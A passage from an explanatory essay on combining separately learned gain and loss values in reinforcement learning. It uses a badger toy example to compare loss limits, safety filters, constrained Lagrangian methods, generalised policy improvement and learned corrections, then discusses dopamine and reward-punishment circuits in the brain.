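With a loss limit of 1, this method makes the right choice in the bank example. Sliding down has a least loss of 5.4, which is above the limit, so the arbitrator rules it out and the badger eats the berries. The arbitrator never adds gains to losses, so the learners don't need a common scale or discount factor. If a programmer measures stings in units ten times smaller, the limit must be ten times larger, but nothing else changes.

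*Learning to be Safe* (2020) puts a limit of this kind on the probability of failure. A learned "safety critic" estimates that probability for each action, and the agent may not take actions above a threshold. This keeps the agent's risk within the threshold as long as some action meets it. At the bottom of the bank, both exits break a limit of 1, so a badger that starts there needs a fallback rule. The fallback rule in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) replaces an unsafe action with the one that has the highest learned safety value.

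The limit doesn't solve the problem in the hive example. Entering has a least loss of 8, so the badger may not enter. Waiting has a least loss of 0 and a gain value of 9, so the badger waits for honey that the arbitrator will never let it take. To see what the badger misses by waiting, suppose there are also berries worth 3 beside the hive.

| Action at the hive | Least loss | Allowed with a limit of 1 | Gain value | Gain value after retraining |
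| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enter | 8 | No | 10 | |
| Wait | 0 | Yes | 9 | 2.7 |
| Eat the berries | 0 | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Leave | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The last column comes from a gain learner whose update considers only permitted actions in the next state:

> G(s, a) ← G(s, a) + α [ g + γ max over permitted b of G(s′, b) − G(s, a) ]

Waiting is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the badger eats the berries. Without the berries, waiting and leaving would both be worth 0, and the badger would lose nothing by doing either.

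Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, prove with a small example that applying the limit only after training can give a worse result than necessary. An ordinary Q-learner heads for a reward of 3 that lies behind an unsafe state. If the agent checks for safety only when it acts, it turns away at the last moment and can then reach only a safe reward of 1. If it learns with the restricted update, it takes a different path from the start and gets 2. In larger versions of this task, the restricted update also needed fewer samples than Q-learning, from 25% fewer with one distracting path to 90% fewer with ten.

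The agent can also apply the limit while it is still collecting experience. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) starts from a behaviour policy that stays within a set of safe states and learns only from those states, so the agent never has to visit a harmful state to learn that it is harmful. This requires a safe policy from the start, which may be hard to construct.

#### What a limit leaves out

A limit on L applies to each decision separately, so it doesn't cap the total loss. Suppose the badger can pick one berry per turn from a thorny bush, gaining 0.5 and losing 1 each time. It could stop after any berry and never be pricked again, so L is 1 for every pick, and a limit of 1 allows them all. If the badger never stops, its losses add up to 10 and its gains to 5.

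A limit of zero closes this gap. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, study this strict case, in which the agent must never reach a failure state. They place a filter between the agent and the world that changes an action only if it could lead to a state from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding failure. The agent learns as if the filter were part of the world. At the hive, the filter might make the agent eat the berries whenever it tries to enter, so the agent would learn that trying to enter is worth 3 and waiting is worth 2.7.

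Oh and colleagues prove that any algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks also converges with this filter, and that the filtered agent ends up performing as well as the best policy that never fails. In their tests on simulated robots, filtered agents broke no safety rules during training and performed at least as well as unfiltered agents by the end. The researchers also cite earlier reports that agents trained without a filter kept proposing unsafe actions when one was added later, and swung back and forth as it overrode them, like the badger that waits at a hive it may not enter.

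The proof assumes a perfect filter, but a learned L contains errors. Even with a perfect filter, the best policy within the limit may not be the best policy for r. At the original hive, a limit below 8 keeps the badger out, so it misses a net gain of 2. A limit of 15 lets it enter even if the stings are worth 12, and it then loses 2. No fixed limit is right for every amount of honey, because checking losses against a limit doesn't involve comparing them with gains.

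### An adjustable price on loss

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the agent a budget: collect as much gain as possible while keeping the expected loss at or below b. The usual method puts a price on loss, written λ (a Lagrange multiplier), and adjusts the price during training. In the version that Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, use, the agent takes the action with the largest

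> Qπ_gain(s, a) − λ [ Qπ_loss(s, a) − b ]

and updates the price after each episode:

> λ ← max(0, λ + η × (loss in the episode − b))

Here η is the step size for updating the weight on loss. The weight rises when the agent exceeds its budget and falls when it stays under. The b in the first formula is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is chosen.

Both values are taken for the agent's current policy π, so they can be added. *SGPC* (2026) trains its policy on the same difference, with both values also taken for the current policy, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this pair of estimates as the usual design. When λ is constant, the method is shared-action learning with losses weighted by λ, and at λ = 1 it maximises r. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on building control, also notes that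 λ acts much like a fixed weight, except that an algorithm sets it.

At the hive, entering is worth 10 − 8λ, and waiting is worth 0.9 times the value of whatever the badger does next. If λ is below 1.25, the badger enters at once. If λ is above 1.25, it leaves, and waiting is worth no more than leaving. The badger no longer freezes for any value of λ.

At the bank, λ, the weight on loss, matters more. If λ is 1, sliding down is worth −5.4 and the badger eats the berries. If λ instead starts at 0, with a budget of 1 and an η of 0.01, the badger first slides down and takes the exit past the hive, which has a gain of 10 and a loss of 17. Each trip raises λ by 0.16. Eating the berries is worth more once λ exceeds about 0.39, so the badger switches to them after three trips. Each trip to the berries has a loss 1 under budget, which lowers λ by 0.01. When λ falls back to about 0.39, the badger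 slides down the bank again.

From then on, assuming its values keep up with the price, it makes one trip down the bank for every 16 trips to the berries. Its average loss is 17/17 = 1, exactly the budget, and its average discounted gain is 3.35, more than the 3 it would get from the berries alone. This solves the problem it was given, but its average return in r is 2.45, less than the 3 it would earn by always eating the berries, and it suffers the worst harm available on one trip in 17. Oh and colleagues object to budgets on expected loss in general because such budgets still permit rare disasters.

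#### Results in a maze

Girstl and colleagues tested a method of this kind in mazes with one, two or three rooms. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.01 per step. Each step inside a marked danger zone counted 1 toward a limit of 5 per episode. The researchers compared how often their agent and standard constrained methods reached the goal within that limit, over 500,000 steps and ten runs per method.

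| Maze | Girstl and colleagues' agent | Best comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One room | about 70% | over 80% |
| Two rooms | over 60% | clearly lower |
| Three rooms | over 30% | clearly lower |

In the one-room maze, the best-performing agents used a rule for setting the penalty weight that also responds to past excesses and to how fast the excess is changing. In the larger mazes, the penalty weight rose too far, and many agents avoided the danger zones so strongly that they got stuck in corners. The hybrid agent was similarly over-cautious in Ms. Pac-Man.

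Part of the agent's lead may come from tuning and exploration rather than from how it combines values. Girstl and colleagues tuned their own agent but ran the standard methods with default settings, and their agent acted at random on a quarter of its steps, which helped it find a way around the danger. A fairer comparison is with their simpler agent, which explored in the same way but trained one network on gain minus λ times loss. The simpler agent did much worse in the larger mazes, though with more training it improved a lot in two rooms.

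The simpler agent learns a single set of values, which goes out of date whenever the weight on losses changes. If the network predicts gains and losses separately, the agent can apply the new weight to predictions that are still correct. As with any re-weighting, they are correct only for the old policy. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) also notes this advantage of separate outputs. When the danger zones moved, Girstl and colleagues retrained only the part of their agent that predicts immediate gains and losses, and the agent changed its route to suit the new zones.

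### Generalised policy improvement

A price keeps the values consistent by making both learners evaluate one changing policy. Another approach builds on the sharper lower bound for the hive, which came from evaluating each learner's greedy policy on both kinds of reward. Let π_gain be the gain learner's policy and π_loss the loss learner's. The agent then needs four tables instead of two. It subtracts within each policy and scores each action by the better result:

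> score(s, a) = max over π in {π_gain, π_loss} of [ Qπ_gain(s, a) − Qπ_loss(s, a) ]

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call this generalised policy improvement. It solves both tasks.

| Task and action | Under the gain-seeking policy | Under the loss-avoiding policy | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank: eat the berries | 3 | 3 | 3 |
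| Bank: slide down | 0.9 × (10 − 17) = −6.3 | 0.9 × (0 − 6) = −5.4 | −5.4 |
| Hive: enter | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hive: wait | 0.9 × (10 − 8) = 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Hive: leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain sum valued sliding down at 3.6, but here the honey comes with its stings.

#### The guarantee

An agent that always takes the action with the highest score does at least as well as either of the two policies, from every state. The proof follows the agent one step at a time:

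1. Suppose the score of an action comes from π_gain. That value equals the reward for the action plus γ times what π_gain earns from the next state.
2. What π_gain earns there is at most the highest score there, because the score takes the better policy and the agent takes the best action.
3. So the score of any action is at most its reward plus γ times the highest score in the next state. The same holds if the score comes from π_loss.
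4. Applying step 3 to the next state, then to the one after, replaces each score with rewards that the agent really collects. After many steps γ has shrunk what remains to almost nothing, so the agent's return is at least the score.

The agent can beat both policies if each is better in a different place. Suppose the badger passes two hives in a row, each with honey worth 10, and the stings are 8 at the first and 12 at the second. The gain-seeking policy enters both and earns 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2, while the loss-avoiding policy enters neither and earns 0. The badger that follows the scores enters only the first and earns 2.

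If the learned values are wrong by up to ε, Barreto and colleagues' guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, errors of 0.1 lower it by 2, the full value of the hive. This is the worst case, and an agent rarely loses that much.

#### The compromise that neither policy would choose

Suppose the badger can go left to berries worth 3, or right to a clearing with three exits.

| Exit from the clearing | Gain | Loss | Total |
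| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large hive | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Empty path | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallen comb | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The gain-seeking policy takes the large hive, so going right under that policy is worth 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8. The loss-avoiding policy takes the empty path, so going right under that policy is worth 0. The score for going right is therefore 0, and the badger goes left for 3. The best plan is to go right and take the comb, which is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

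The plain sum does better here. It values going right at 0.9 × (10 − 0) = 9, which is twice the true value, so the badger goes right. At the clearing no later choices remain, so the sums are correct and the badger takes the comb. Generalised policy improvement would also choose the comb at the clearing, but it never sends the badger there, because neither of the policies it evaluates would take the comb.

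A second theorem by Barreto and colleagues bounds the shortfall by how much the new task differs from tasks the agent has solved before. The bound is too loose to help much here. For a move that leads up to this choice, it is about 312, while the badger loses 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35.

The agent can fix the mistake by evaluating its own new policy, which takes the comb, and adding it to the set. Going right then scores 4.5. But Barreto and colleagues point out that the newest policy is always at least as good as the older ones, so the agent may as well discard them. It then repeatedly evaluates and improves a single policy, which is shared-action learning again. The method is most useful when an agent already has several policies and must act before it can learn a new one.

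*Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* models people as reusing earlier strategies by generalised policy improvement. The model includes only the strategies that were best in training because, in that experiment, including every strategy would make its predictions the same as those of planning from scratch.

#### Tests with good and bad objects

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated four-room building, where an agent had to reach a goal while picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones. There were 250 tasks of 20,000 steps each. In each task, the three classes of object had new random values between −1 and 1, so an object could be a gain in one task and a loss in the next.

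Their agent predicted how much of each class each old policy would collect, instead of using separate gain and loss tables. It multiplied these predictions by the classes' new values to get the value of every old policy in the new task. On average, it earned more than twice as much reward per task as a rival agent that also reused old policies, and that rival earned about twice as much as Q-learning.

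The scores are never too high, because they are the values of real policies, and the plain sum is never too low, so the true optimal value lies between them. For going right to the clearing, the score is 0, the optimal value is 4.5 and the sum is 9. Hunt and colleagues call generalised policy improvement pessimistic and the plain sum optimistic. In their tests on a small grid, generalised policy improvement did well when the two tasks required opposite directions, and averaging the values did well when one route could serve both. Neither worked when the best plan was unlike either learned policy, as with the fallen comb. In harder simulations of this kind, generalised policy improvement mostly led a jointed arm to second-best targets, but it led a simulated ant to the best target almost every time.

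### Learned corrections

Instead of replacing the sum, an agent can learn how wrong it is. Bouton and colleagues, whose driving example appeared earlier, keep the separately trained values fixed and add a neural network, δ, that learns the difference:

> Q\*(s, a) ≈ (combined separate values) + δ(s, a)

The network trains on the undivided reward by Q-learning. Its target is the reward plus γ times the largest corrected value in the next state.

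If δ is a table that starts at zero, this is ordinary Q-learning that starts from the combined values, so it converges to Q\* under the usual conditions. Suppose the combined values are the plain sum and the step size is 0.5. At the hive, the badger enters after 30 waits, as it did with shared-action updates. At the bank, the badger slides down once and loses 6, which lowers the value of sliding down from 3.6 to −0.9. The badger then eats the berries on every later trip. In the task with the fallen comb, the badger already goes right on the first trip, and the correction only lowers the value of going right from 9 towards 4.5.

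The correction only ever has to lower the sum, and the agent has a reason to test each overvalued action. Testing works well for finding a fallen comb, but the agent finds brambles by getting hurt.

A neural network is not guaranteed to converge. Bouton and colleagues warn that their correction could settle on a poor solution, or make the agent worse at first because the network starts with random weights. The correction also needs the full state, although they expect it to be easier to learn than the whole value.

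An agent can compute Hunt and colleagues' exact correction from the two learned policies and the moves it has observed, without seeing any rewards. An approximation that needs less computation did almost as well in most tasks, but worse with a point moving on a plane. Using the generalised policy improvement score as a lower bound on the corrected value fixed that case.

An agent can sometimes bound the correction in advance. For agents that keep their choices partly random, *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) proves that the average of two optimal values is too high by no more than a measure of how much the two policies differ. But for policies without any randomness, that measure is infinite unless the policies are identical, so the bound is no use for a badger whose gain and loss learners each have one favourite action.

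#### Boats and crosswalks

Bouton and colleagues tested corrections on a ten-boat fishery similar to the one Russell and Zimdars used. Each season, a manager decides what share of the local fish each boat may catch. The agents trained on 160,000 samples in all.

| Method | Score over 100 seasons |
| --- | --- |
| Every boat always takes 30% | 12.47 |
| Sum of values learned for one boat alone | 12.62 |
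| One network per boat, trained directly on the shared reward | 13.7 |
| Sum with learned correction | 13.9 |

The plain sum barely beat a fixed rule. The correction recovered most of what the sum had missed. The correction used 60,000 of the samples, and the single-boat learner used the rest.

Their second test was a car approaching a crosswalk partly hidden by an obstacle, with up to ten pedestrians. The car received 1 for getting through, −1 for a collision, and 0 if it took longer than 20 seconds. A learner trained with a single pedestrian supplied one value per pedestrian, and the car combined these either by adding them or by taking the smallest for each action. Taking the smallest, which they call max-min, makes the car respond to the pedestrian it is most likely to hit. Adding gives a safe pedestrian as much influence as one in danger.

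| Method | Average time to cross |
| --- | --- |
| Single network trained on all pedestrians | 10.70 s |
| Sum | 10.06 s |
| Sum with correction | 9.84 s |
| Smallest value | 9.65 s |
| Smallest value with correction | 8.38 s |

Each row shows the fastest policy that had no collisions in 1,000 simulations, after a search over training settings with the same total of one million samples. Taking the smallest value without a correction beat the corrected sum, so the choice of combination mattered about as much as the correction did. Having no collisions in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true collision rate as high as about 3 in 1,000, so these policies are not proven safe.

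The max-min rule works here because each pedestrian's value already includes both the reward for crossing and the penalty for a collision. It fails with one gain learner and one loss learner because gain values are never below zero and losses, counted as negative, are never above it. The smaller of the two is therefore always the loss, and the badger would ignore honey. It would correctly eat the berries at the bank, but it would never enter the hive, since entering scores −8 and waiting and leaving both score 0. A correction could fix this, but only after random exploration had led the badger into the hive three times, at a step size of 0.5, and raised the value of entering above zero.

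## What the result requires of a brain with separate reward and punishment learning

An animal can carry out only one action at a time. If its brain predicts rewards and punishments in separate circuits and then adds the predictions, it is in the same position as the badger with two learners. Experiments would have to establish whether any brain does this, but how the learners update determines when the sums would be right.

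### Four places where the circuits can differ

Each circuit learns from the error in its update, which neuroscientists call a teaching signal. If the two circuits have nothing in common except the animal's present action, a, their errors are

> gain error = g + γ_g Q_gain(s′_g, a_g) − Q_gain(s_g, a)
>
> loss error = ℓ + γ_l Q_loss(s′_l, a_l) − Q_loss(s_l, a)

The subscripts g and l show whether a discount factor, information about the situation or an assumed next action belongs to the gain circuit or the loss circuit. If these three are the same in both circuits, and g and ℓ are in the same units, the gain error minus the loss error is the error of a single learner trained on the undivided reward. A brain that adds the two predictions therefore has to match the circuits in all four respects.

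The next action has to be that of the animal as a whole. It could be the action the animal is about to take, the action with the largest sum of gain and loss values, or an average over all the actions it might take, weighted by how likely each one is.

Reward and punishment predictions need the same units only at the point where the brain adds them. A circuit could store punishments on a scale ten times finer than rewards if the brain divides its output by ten before adding.

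Unequal discounting makes the badger set off for hives that it then refuses to enter. The review *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* describes monkeys whose dopamine responses to a cue shrank as the reward's delay grew, at a rate similar to the discounting in each animal's own choices. The decline was roughly hyperbolic, steep at first and flatter later. With such a curve, gain and loss values can still be summed for a fixed policy, because the proof holds for any delay weights that both circuits share. But the animal's preferences can reverse as time passes. If an outcome n steps away counts for 1/(1 + n) of its size, berries worth 3 now beat honey worth 5 one step later, by 3 to 2.5. Two steps earlier, the honey wins by 1.25 to 1. An animal with a single learner would show the same reversal.

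The circuits also need the same information, just as the loss learner needed to smell which hives held honey. Suppose the badger is hungry half the time, enters the hive when hungry and leaves when full. The table gives the values a hungry badger would assign to walking to the hive, with γ = 0.9.

| Circuits that receive the hunger signal | Gain value | Loss value | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
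| Both | 9 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Gain circuit only | 9 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Neither | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

If neither circuit receives the hunger signal, the sum is still the correct average over all visits, but it is too low for a hungry badger. The large error occurs when only one circuit receives the signal.

### One policy with two evaluators

An actor-critic agent keeps its policy and its predictions in separate parts. The actor holds the policy. The critic predicts V(s), the return that the agent can expect from state s under that policy. After each action the critic calculates its error, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action if the error was positive and less likely if it was negative. With two critics, the errors are

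> gain error = g + γ V_gain(s′) − V_gain(s)
>
> loss error = ℓ + γ V_loss(s′) − V_loss(s)

Each critic's formula uses that critic's value for the state the agent reached and has no term for the next action. That value reflects what the agent tends to do there. Since there is only one actor, both critics' values reflect the same future behavior. The actor learns from the gain error minus the loss error.

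Suppose the badger at the hive starts by choosing at random among its three actions. Once the critics have learned to evaluate this policy, the hive has a gain value of 4.76 and a loss value of 3.81.

| Action | Gain error | Loss error | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enter | 5.24 | 4.19 | 1.05 |
| Wait | −0.48 | −0.38 | −0.10 |
| Leave | −4.76 | −3.81 | −0.95 |

The actor learns to enter more often and wait or leave less often, and the critics' values rise towards 10 and 8. By then waiting has a net error of −0.2, so the badger does not freeze.

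This design ensures only that both critics assume the same next action. The critics can still differ in units, discounting or information, and their values lag behind an actor that is changing quickly. The design also depends on having a single actor. Wang and Uchibe mention early models in which reward and punishment each had their own actor and critic. An actor trained only on the gain error would learn to enter the hive, one trained only on the loss error would learn to stay out, and the brain would again have to merge two conflicting policies.

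### What dopamine recordings say about the next action

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send signals to the striatum, a deep brain region involved in choosing actions. They fire more when a reward, or a cue that predicts one, is better than expected, and less when it is worse. In the leading theory, this firing is the error signal that trains the brain's predictions. If the theory is right, the neurons' response to a set of options should show which next action the prediction is based on.

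Suppose one cue brings juice on 75% of trials and another on 25%, and a monkey picks the better cue four times in five. Three learning rules predict different values at the moment both cues appear:

| Rule | Monkey is about to pick the 75% cue | Monkey is about to pick the 25% cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sarsa | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Q-learning | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Critic that averages over the policy | 0.65 | 0.65 |

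Morris and colleagues (2006) recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys choosing between cues with different reward probabilities. The responses followed the value of the cue the monkey was about to pick, as Sarsa predicts. Roesch and colleagues (2007) got a different result in rats choosing between rewards that differed in size or delay. The neurons' first response followed the better option, even when the rat then chose the other one, which fits Q-learning.

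Timing may explain part of the conflict. *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* found that the neurons' response in monkeys did not depend on the choice between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds after the cues appeared, but was larger between 0.25 and 0.65 seconds when the animal chose the more valuable option. The difference between choices became significant after only five choice trials, and within a trial it appeared as early as 130 milliseconds before the eye movement that indicated the monkey's choice. This pattern would make both earlier reports partly right, though the species and the tasks also differed. The effect was clear in the population but significant in only 11 of 99 single neurons, where about two would be expected by chance.

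Researchers disagree about what the later response is for. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, a review, assumes that the chosen value exists only after the decision, and infers that dopamine neurons train other regions but do not select the option themselves. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* reports that the neurons are already active when the options appear, and that their activity then reflects both an option's value and the monkey's selection. If so, the signal could influence the choice as well as reflect it.

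However, a brain that adds separately learned reward and punishment values can get correct totals with either Sarsa or Q-learning, as long as both circuits apply the rule to the whole animal's choices. The totals can be wrong when the reward circuit learns as if the animal will take the most rewarding action and the punishment circuit learns as if it will take the least painful one. When the options differ only in reward, the most rewarding action is also the best overall, so Roesch and colleagues' result is compatible with Q-learning whether the reward circuit uses the most rewarding action or the best overall one.

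A test would need a cue that leads to a later choice involving both a reward and a punishment. Suppose the choice is whether to enter a hive with honey worth 10 and stings worth 12, and a trained animal always refuses. One step earlier, with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward circuit would predict 9 if it assumes its own favourite action and 0 if it assumes the animal's real choice. If the stings were worth 8 and the animal always entered, a punishment circuit would predict 0 if it assumes its own favourite action and 7.2 if it assumes the animal's real choice.

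Dopamine signals appear to reflect rewards far enough in the future for such a test. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* describes a task in which monkeys searched for the one rewarding target among three, then chose it again to collect more rewards. Finding the target took up to three tries, and the monkeys succeeded on 17–33% of first tries, 47–50% of second tries and 76–89% of third tries. The laboratory's two earlier studies had found that dopamine neurons encode the expected value of several future rewards in this task, but the task had no punishment competing with the rewards.

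### One value for each kind of reward

A change in the body can change a reward's value before an animal has time to relearn it. In one experiment, rats learned that the appearance of one lever meant sweet juice in the mouth and the appearance of another meant unpleasantly salty water. Researchers then injected drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a condition the rats had never been in. The rats immediately began to approach the salt lever. A learner with a single value for that lever would have kept avoiding it until the salt had tasted good at least once.

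Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, explain this with a separate value for each kind of reward, such as food, water or salt. Every value learns from its own reward with a critic's update, without any maximum over actions. The animal then adds them, using its present needs as weights:

> V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

The weight m for salt could be negative when the body has too much salt and positive when it has too little, so the same table can predict a loss one day and a gain the next. This works because the table predicts only the amount of salt the animal will get. A table learned on the assumption that the animal takes the action that brings the most salt would overstate the danger to an animal that avoids salt.

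Millidge and colleagues prove that the weighted values add up for a fixed policy, and their proof requires constant weights and a single discount factor. They note that people discount money much more slowly than food or water. They would allow a separate discount factor for each reward, but the summed values would then no longer exactly match those of a single learner.

The averages in the proof depend on the policy that produced the experience, although the proof doesn't mention one. In the main illustration, an agent takes 1,000 random steps on a 6-by-6 grid with three objects, so the values are those of random wandering. New weights give the old behaviour's values under the new needs. These can be quite different from the optimal values, which the researchers claim the new weights give immediately.

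Suppose a rat can enter a chamber with one sugar dispenser and one salt dispenser, and can use only one per visit. It has always chosen sugar, so the chamber's learned salt value is 0. When the rat becomes short of salt and its weight for salt rises to 5, the chamber's weighted salt value is still 5 × 0 = 0, so the rat has no reason to go in for salt. If it had earlier chosen at random, the learned salt value would be 0.5 and the weighted value 2.5, half of the 5 it could get by choosing salt. The lever experiment could not reveal this problem, because the juice or salt water went into the rat's mouth whatever the rat did next.

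In a simulated room where the valuable object changed from time to time, the model adapted much faster than a single learner and about as well as the successor representation, which stores how often each state leads to each other one. The model needed to store only 108 numbers, compared with 1,296 for the successor representation. Both methods still needed some relearning after each change. The researchers attributed this to limited experience, but values left over from the previous policy would have the same effect.

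#### Evidence from 19 neurons

The model predicts that some dopamine neurons should respond more to one kind of reward than to another. To test this, Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 neurons in one monkey, which had learned cues for different amounts of juice and banana. The responses of 7 neurons depended on the kind of reward as well as its value. None of 1,000 shuffles of the reward labels produced as many. Across neurons, the responses to the largest juice reward and the largest banana reward were uncorrelated, although the monkey liked both. The researchers call the evidence preliminary because it comes from one animal.

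The monkey saw only one cue on each of these trials, so it had no choice to make. The data therefore bear on whether the brain has separate errors for different rewards, but they can't show what future behavior each error is based on. The monkey's earlier choices ranked juice against banana, which is evidence of a common scale for those two rewards but not for rewards and punishments.

Most of the neurons seemed to carry mixtures of the two errors. Mixing is harmless if all the learners assume the same next action, because a weighted mixture of their errors is then exactly the error for the same mixture of rewards. If each learner instead assumed the next action that was best by its own values, a mixed signal would not match any single learner's error. Millidge and colleagues simulated a network that learned correct values from mixed signals, but its task lasted one step, so its errors had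 no term for future value.

They also describe a version in which need affects learning, because full animals learn little about food. The step size then grows with the square of the need, so an animal at half its maximum need learns a quarter as fast as it would at maximum need. Gain and loss circuits would then often learn at different speeds, which can leave the sum of their values wrong for a long time.

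### Dividing one reward among several learners

Reward Bases assumes that each circuit receives its own reward signal. Rothkopf and Ballard (2010), in *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior*, address the harder case where the brain receives only one overall reward, G, and several learners, which they call modules, must work out their own shares. The agent picks one action for all the active modules, at random but with a bias towards larger summed values. The modules learn from that action, as in Sprague and Ballard's modular Sarsa.

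Each module keeps an estimate, R_i, of its own reward in the present situation. Whenever the total of the estimates misses G, every active module corrects its own by a fraction β of the gap:

> R_i ← R_i + β (G − the sum of all active modules' estimates)

Suppose a food module and a pain module both start with estimates of zero and are always active together at the hive. The overall reward is 10 − 8 = 2, and both estimates settle at 1, so their sum is correct but neither estimate is. If the badger then finds the same honey in an abandoned hive, where only the food module is active, that module's estimate rises towards 10. When the badger returns to the hive with bees, the sum is too high. As the two situations alternate, the estimates approach 10 and −8.

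The method therefore depends on the modules being active in different combinations. A gain module and a loss module that were always active together could never separate their shares. Rothkopf and Ballard add that a wrong share causes a serious error in the values, since an extra constant c at every step adds c/(1 − γ) to the value. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 per step adds 1.

They tested the method on a version of Singh and Cohn's 5-by-5 grid. Each episode had 50 steps, three foods drawn from 15 and one predator drawn from five. The estimates approached the true rewards when β was between 0.01 and 0.2, but not when it was 0.5. Each correction multiplies the gap between the observed reward and the sum of the estimates by 1 − kβ, where k is the number of active modules. With four modules and β = 0.5, that factor is −1, so the gap changes sign at every visit and never shrinks. Weighting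 each module's corrections by the uncertainty of its estimate worked fastest.

In a second test, a simulated person walked along a path for 1,000 episodes of 325 steps, with two or three tasks active at a time. Starting from random estimates, the modules recovered their separate rewards of 1 for avoiding an obstacle, 4 for picking up litter and 0.8 for staying on the path. Each module received only its own part of the situation, so predicting a shared choice from partial information remains a problem. Rothkopf and Ballard assume that modules active together interfere with each other little enough for this to be a good approximation.

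### Which published models would add up

Psychiatric and biological models often have separate parts for reward and punishment, but those parts assume quite different futures.

| Model | Future assumed by the learners | How the agent combines them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split Q-learning | Most gain for one, least loss for the other | Sum, weighted in one version |
| MaxPain | Most gain for one, most loss for the other | Weighted combination |
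| Wang and Uchibe's coupled learners | Each starts from the other's policy and tilts it | Mixture of two policies |
| Reward Bases | The behaviour during learning | Sum weighted by present needs |
| Rothkopf and Ballard's modules | The agent's shared action | Random choice favouring large sums |
| Opponent actor learning | None, in its published one-step form | Random choice favouring a large "Go" minus "NoGo" |

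Split Q-learning is separately greedy. In *A Story of Two Streams*, each table updates from its own largest next value and the agent acts on the sum, so a badger built this way would freeze at the hive. The paper reports that split agents beat standard ones on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from several decks. That is a bandit task, so separate maximization cannot affect the ranking of the decks. The split agents also did well in Pac-Man, where separate maximization could affect the ranking of actions. *Split Q Learning* reports better results than Q-learning only in certain conditions.

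The model's treatment of memory also disturbs the common scale. Before each correction, the model multiplies the old estimate by a factor λ, which in the addiction setting is 1 for gains and about 0.5 for losses. With a step size of α, the estimate of an immediate loss then settles at α/(1 − λ + α) of its true size. For α = 0.1 that is one sixth, so stings of 12 count as 2 and the badger enters for honey worth 10. For α = 0.5, the same stings count as 6. This setting is meant to produce a bias towards gains, but the strength of the bias depends on the step size.

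Descriptions of MaxPain conflict. In Wang and Uchibe's account, the punishment learner uses the worst next value in its own table. According to *A Story of Two Streams*, both learners pick their next actions from one shared table. Even then, the learners would assume different futures, since one would take the best action in that table and the other the worst. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024), which extends MaxPain, also sorts experience into separate memories for the two learners, according to how strongly the pain-seeking policy favours it.

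Wang and Uchibe's own learners come closer to evaluating the same future behaviour. The gain learner's next step starts from the pain-avoiding policy and shifts towards larger gains, while the loss learner's starts from the goal-seeking policy and shifts towards larger losses. Each learner's values therefore depend on the other's policy, but the two still evaluate different policies and can use different discount factors. The agent mixes the two policies without adding the values, so the inequality for the plain sum doesn't apply to its behaviour. In grid worlds and simulated robot navigation, the coupling improved safety and made learning more stable than in the earlier designs.

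Opponent actor learning has only one set of predictions, although it looks like a two-learner model. In *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, a single critic learns from rewards and punishments together, and its error trains two actors, "Go", which promotes an action, and "NoGo", which suppresses it. In the equations of *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia*, a positive error raises the Go weight and lowers the NoGo weight, each in proportion to its present size. Suppose both weights start at 1, the critic starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1. Entering the hive brings a total of 2, so the Go weight rises to 1.2 and the NoGo weight falls to 0.8. The model never learns that the stings were worth 8. According to *A cholinergic feedback circuit to regulate striatal population uncertainty*, the agent's choice depends on the weighted difference between the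 Go and NoGo weights. These equations have no future term, but extending the critic to several steps would not create the additivity problem, because the critic would still predict one total for one policy.
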